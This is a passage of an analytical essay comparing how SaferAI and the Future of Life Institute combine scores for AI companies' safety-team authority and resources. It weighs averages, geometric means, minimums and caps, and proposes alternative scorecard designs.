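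The geometric mean makes sense as a compromise only if a mark of 80 represents twice as much authority as a mark of 40, and no rater can measure authority that precisely. It also gives a company a score of zero if either mark is zero.

The choice of rule also affects what companies do. Writing a better description of a board committee might take a lawyer a few days, while employing fifty testers costs millions of dollars a year. Under the average, Company A could raise its score from 50 to 60 by earning a perfect authority score without hiring anyone. The same change would raise its geometric mean only to about 45 and leave its minimum at 20.

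### SaferAI's arithmetic

SaferAI combines its criteria mainly through weighted averages, so a company can usually make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. For example, a company that abandoned a moderately good plan for discovering unknown risks would lose 1.75 points overall, but it could gain about 1.9 points by describing a board committee well enough to score 75%. Searching for unknown risks takes researchers, time and computing power, whereas a board committee mostly takes directors' time.

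Stelling and colleagues publish a score for each of their four dimensions, so anyone can recalculate the totals using a different rule for combining the scores. This shows how much the totals depend on the rule. It can't show how SaferAI would weigh resources against authority, because none of the dimensions measures resources.

| Company | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
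| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 17 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.3 | 19.2 | 11 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |

Anthropic comes first on the average because its 49% for governance offsets its 21% for risk analysis. OpenAI's scores are more even, so it comes first under the other two rules. Its lead on the geometric mean is less than a point, too small to mean much, but it also overtakes Anthropic when the slightly different scores in the study's detailed tables are used. Anthropic therefore ranks first in SaferAI's ratings partly because SaferAI chose to let good governance make up for weak risk analysis.

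SaferAI does use a substitute rule in a few places, where a company can reach the same goal by two routes and take the higher score. For example, a company can show that its security is good enough by specifying its measures and providing proof that they work, or by having outsiders verify them. Strong outside verification would then make the company's own proof matter less to its score. This hasn't raised any company's score so far. None of the twelve companies scored more than 25% for outside verification of its security or its safeguards against misuse, and every company that scored anything did better by specifying its measures and providing its own proof.

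Elsewhere, SaferAI uses a rule close to taking the lower of two scores. A company can earn partial credit for having a process to gather proof that its security is sufficient, but it can't score more than 50% unless it has provided the proof. Amazon scored highest, at 50%.

SaferAI's researchers therefore know how to write rules for both substitutes and complements, but they applied neither to authority and resources. This is little evidence of how they view the relationship, because their scorecard has no separate mark for resources to combine with the marks for authority.

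### The Future of Life Institute's averages

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can treat authority and resources as complements because the institute doesn't set weights within a domain. A reviewer could give a company an F for its safety framework because its powerful safety officer has no staff. SaferAI's formula doesn't allow that kind of judgment.

But the institute averages the reviewers' grades. Suppose one reviewer gives this company an F, worth 0 points, and another gives it a C, worth 2.0, because the officer's powers are impressive. The company gets a D, worth 1.0, which neither reviewer thought it deserved. The published grade combines two views of how authority works, and readers can't tell how much each contributed because individual grades are confidential.

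The Future of Life Institute also averages scores across domains, so a high score in one can offset a low score in another, whether or not the reviewers believe authority can substitute for resources. This matters because much of the indirect evidence about resources is in a different domain from the evidence about authority. According to the institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest for existential safety only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. A company that cut this research would get a lower grade in that domain, but could make up for it with a better legal structure or whistleblowing policy.

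A minimum rule across domains would prevent that, but it would also give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ overall, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The geometric mean would have much the same problem, since a zero in one domain would reduce a company's whole score to zero. Meta and Mistral would get the same grade, although the reviewers found large differences between them.

### What the criteria ask for

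SaferAI's wording suggests that it treats authority and resources as complements. Its criterion for an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources" combines the two in one item. According to the checklist that Stelling and colleagues used, the officer "must also have the relevant staffing" to carry out the job, so, read literally, an officer without staff does not meet the criterion.

Several other criteria pair a formal role with the means to perform it. An advisory committee needs enough expertise in risk, and outside auditors should ideally have sufficient access as well as independence. A company's internal search for unknown risks needs adequate resources, time and access to the model. In the earlier version of the scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, all five leading developers got 0% on the criterion that included those resources.

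The marks don't follow the wording as strictly. The checklist for the risk officer has no rule like the 50% limit on security proof, so an officer whose staffing is unknown can still get a high mark, as Anthropic's 75% shows.

A combined item also makes a partial mark hard to interpret. A company could score 25% because it has a powerful officer with no staff, or because it has a large risk department whose head has no power. The two companies would need different advice, but a reader who sees only the marks can't tell them apart.

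The Future of Life Institute's descriptions of its two indicators on authority are weaker evidence that ratings treat authority and resources as complements. Neither description mentions staff, money or computing power, although the evidence sheets that reviewers receive include some information about these resources.

### What the reviewers' comments suggest

The institute advised xAI both to build a substantial safety team and to tie its danger thresholds to deployment decisions. If the institute had thought authority could replace staff, it might have recommended only the second change, which costs much less.

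OpenAI has the opposite problem. It has several safety teams, and two reviewers singled it out for assessing the broadest range of risks. The institute still faulted it for letting leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, so extensive testing evidently did not make up for the group's weak authority.

These comments are evidence against the idea that either authority or resources can fully replace the other. They are weaker evidence that the two are complements, because a reviewer who simply added up strengths and weaknesses would have made the same criticisms.

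Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are more informative cases. Both have dedicated safety teams, but neither has published a safety framework, so outsiders can see little sign that those teams have any authority. The reviewers still raised both companies' grades slightly for having the teams. A reviewer who treated authority as a strict requirement would have given no credit for a team without it.

The grades for safety frameworks allow a rough version of the formal test:

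| | Evident safety team | No evident safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Anthropic B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- | xAI D |
| No published framework | Z.ai D-, Alibaba Cloud D- | DeepSeek F, Mistral F |

Among companies without a framework, those with an evident team score 0.7 grade points higher (a D- rather than an F). Among companies with a framework, Meta scores 0.7 points higher than xAI. A team adds the same amount with or without a framework, as it would if their effects were additive. But replacing Meta with Anthropic increases the second difference to 1.7 points, which makes teams and frameworks look like strong complements.

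The result depends entirely on which company represents the top left of the table, so the test shows very little. The companies also differ in many other ways, and a published framework is a poor measure of authority, since xAI's names nobody who can stop a release. A better test would need a company with strong authority and hardly any safety staff, but none of the nine is known to have both.

### Substitute, complement or stand-in?

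The best argument for treating authority as a substitute for resources is that authority helps a safety team get them. If a safety officer can delay every launch until the tests are finished, the chief executive has a good reason to pay for more testers. A rater who sees a firm veto could therefore reasonably worry less about how many testers the company has today.

This argument is partly right, but under it authority is a way to get resources, not a replacement for them. Testers still have to do the work, hiring and training them can take months, and the officer needs some expert staff to know which tests to demand. NASA's safety officials could object to a launch but often lacked the information to win the argument. A rater who expects a veto to bring in more testers should check whether it has done so.

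The case that the ratings treat authority and resources as complements rests on SaferAI's wording, the institute's advice, and the EU code's paired duties to assign responsibility and provide resources. However, asking for both doesn't imply that either is less useful without the other. A rater who believed they were complements would have to give less credit for authority at companies that lack staff. SaferAI's checklist implies such a rule for the risk officer, but SaferAI doesn't clearly apply it in its marks, and the institute's published grades are too broad to show whether it uses one.

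A third possibility is that raters grade authority because it is easier to see than headcounts. The mark for authority may then become an unintended proxy for resources. This would be fairly harmless if companies with clear lines of authority also tended to fund safety well, since readers could infer both from one mark.

The available evidence gives little reason to assume that a safety team's authority indicates its resources. Google DeepMind has one of the better records of safety research, but SaferAI gave it 11% for governance, the third-lowest score of the twelve companies. G42 has the second-highest governance score but is not among the leading developers. A company that knows raters use authority as a stand-in for resources could also improve its paperwork without increasing its safety budget.

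What companies disclose explains the Future of Life Institute's choice of indicators better than it explains SaferAI's choice of criteria. The institute designed its indicators around disclosures, and its survey question about safety staff suggests that it considers staffing important. SaferAI grades written promises, and a company can promise a protected budget as easily as a board committee. SaferAI could therefore have a criterion for protected budgets even if no company disclosed its spending. Most companies would score zero on it, but most also score zero on SaferAI's existing criterion for having an executive risk officer.

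Using authority as a stand-in for resources affects a company's grade much like treating it as a substitute. A company whose safety team has an impressive veto but few testers gets credit for the veto and may lose nothing for having few testers, even if every reviewer believes that both are necessary.

### Scorecards that would settle the question

A rater could make its position clear in at least three ways. The table applies them to the two imaginary companies.

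| Design | Company A (80 and 20) | Company B (50 and 50) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 30 on each mark, then an average | Fails | 50 | A small difference near the cutoff can decide the result |
| One combined indicator, using the geometric mean | 40 | 50 | Readers can't see which input is short |
| Separate published marks | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 | No single ranking |

#### A minimum on each

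Requiring a minimum score for both authority and resources, then averaging the two, fits the common-sense view that a company needs some of each but can trade one for the other once it has enough. The cutoff is hard to choose, though. SaferAI's scale jumps from 25% to 50%, so with a minimum of 30%, a single disputed judgment could decide whether a company passed.

A gentler version would extend the limit that SaferAI already uses for security proof. For example, a company's score for its risk officer might be capped at 50% unless it disclosed how many people worked for the officer. This change alone would have little effect, since Anthropic would fall from 75% to 50% on that criterion but lose only about 0.2 points overall.

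Capping the score for the whole governance dimension would have more effect. Suppose SaferAI capped governance scores at 25% until a company published its safety headcount. If neither company published one, Anthropic's overall score would drop from 34% to about 28%, and OpenAI's from 33% to about 31%. Anthropic would lose first place, and could regain it by publishing its headcount. That seems a good incentive, although it would reward disclosure even if the headcount was small, so the rater would still have to judge whether it was adequate.

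#### A combined indicator

A combined indicator could measure whether the safety team can use its own money to run a test that a product manager opposes, and can delay the launch until the results are in. A company might score 25% if the team has only the authority or only the money, and 75% if it has both. This scale treats them as complements because having both earns more than twice as much as having one. NASA's later arrangement, in which projects do not fund the people who oversee them, would score well on funding.

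SaferAI's criterion for a risk officer with sufficient resources in effect grades authority and resources together. It would work better if SaferAI stated how much credit an officer without staff can earn and published separate scores for authority and resources.

#### Separate marks

Separate marks for authority and resources require the fewest assumptions, and readers could combine them however they liked. An insurer worried about the weakest point might look only at the lower mark, while a job applicant might care more about whether the safety team has computing power. Companies would presumably advertise their higher mark, and journalists would probably average the two.

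Separate marks for authority and resources still seem the best place to start, because nobody knows how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. The bank studies did not measure risk officers' staff or budgets, and no comparable study of AI companies exists. A rater that combined the marks with a geometric mean today would be guessing at the relationship, and the resulting score would look more precise than the evidence allows. The rater could instead publish both marks and cap the overall grade of any company that scores very low on either. The cap would reflect the one point on which the evidence is reasonably strong, that a safety team with no power or no means of finding problems can't do much.

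All of these designs need a mark for resources, which neither rater has. The institute could create one from its existing survey question about safety staff and a new question about their share of the company's computing power. SaferAI could start with companies' promises and give more credit for a stated amount than for the word "sufficient".
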